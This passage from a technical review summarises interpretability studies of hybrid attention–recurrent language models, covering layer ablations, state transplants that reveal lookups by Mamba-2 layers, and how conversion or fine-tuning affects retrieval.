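*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) provides a partial check of Zeng and colleagues' analysis, using Qwen3.5-0.8B. When layers were removed one at a time, removing attention layer 15 lowered general test scores the most, followed by recurrent layer 0. In Zeng and colleagues' analysis, layer 15 is the first reader and layer 0 is the start of the Encode block. The Address block's layers weren't among the most damaging to remove,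 as expected if removing one layer at a time misses their joint effect.

Removing all 18 recurrent layers from this model raised perplexity about 35,200-fold, compared with 82-fold for removing its six attention layers. But the first removal took out three times as many layers, and both also removed feed-forward networks. Falcon-H1-0.5B allows a fairer comparison because every block runs attention and Mamba-2 in parallel, so either can be disabled alone. Disabling Mamba-2 raised perplexity 53-fold, compared with 3.2-fold for attention. The recurrent part therefore matters more for predicting ordinary text, even though attention performs most of the precise lookups.

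### Retrieval after the last attention layer

Kale and colleagues also found that recurrent layers can sometimes do a lookup themselves. In a typical hybrid, several recurrent layers follow the last attention layer. The researchers replaced the states of these layers with states from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped locations, and left the question and everything else unchanged. If the layers look up Alice in their own states, the answer should move towards Bob's original location.

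Exchanging the states raised the odds of the new place against the old one in four of seven hybrids. In Nemotron-H, the odds rose in all 200 stories, by an average factor of 2.7. The effect followed the name even when the researchers rearranged the lines of the story. The top answer rarely changed, because the last attention layer had already given the original place a large lead. When the researchers left out that layer's update at the last token, exchanging the states increased the share of stories in which Nemotron-H chose the new place by 22 percentage points.

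This contradicts the claim that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on attention, although attention still performs most retrieval. RecurrentGemma, one of the models behind that claim, showed no such lookup. Its state is a vector updated entry by entry, so it can't store values under keys as Mamba-2 does. Two other models use Mamba-2 but also showed no lookup, so a suitable state isn't sufficient. One of them is the parent of a smaller model that does show the lookup. The task also matters, since Nemotron-H could look up places this way but not numbers.

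### How far the division of labour extends

These studies use short, artificial lists in which every fact has the same form. Questions about ordinary documents may require a model to resolve pronouns, combine passages or work out what to look for, and other layers may contribute to those tasks. The transplants also need pairs of prompts that match almost token for token, which are hard to construct from natural text.

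The query may contain more than the name of a key, since Kale and colleagues found that the transferred vector also carries some information about the fact's position in the list. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, used similar patching on 22 transformers to classify whether they retrieve by position, by key or by a direct pointer to the answer. Position was the most common method in every model that encodes token positions the same way in all its layers, while the key or the pointer was the most common in every model that varies this encoding between layers. What a query specifies may therefore also depend on how the attention layers encode position.

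Hybrids converted from transformers may use their recurrent layers differently. *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (2025) reports that some converted hybrids rely almost entirely on softmax attention and bypass the linear-attention part. In such a model, transplanting a recurrent block might have no effect. The Qwen and Granite results cover only two model families, and the models tested were trained as hybrids from the start.

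Further training can also disrupt the lookup. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned converted hybrids on worked mathematical solutions. The 9-billion-parameter HypeNet's accuracy at finding a hidden fact in 256,000 tokens fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. In a 5-billion-parameter version, restoring only the matrices that produce queries and keys in the softmax layers raised accuracy on a related test from 65.4% to 76.4%. The restored matrices therefore still worked with the vectors they received from the fine-tuned recurrent layers. Running the transplantation test before and after fine-tuning would show whether those recurrent layers had kept the same role.
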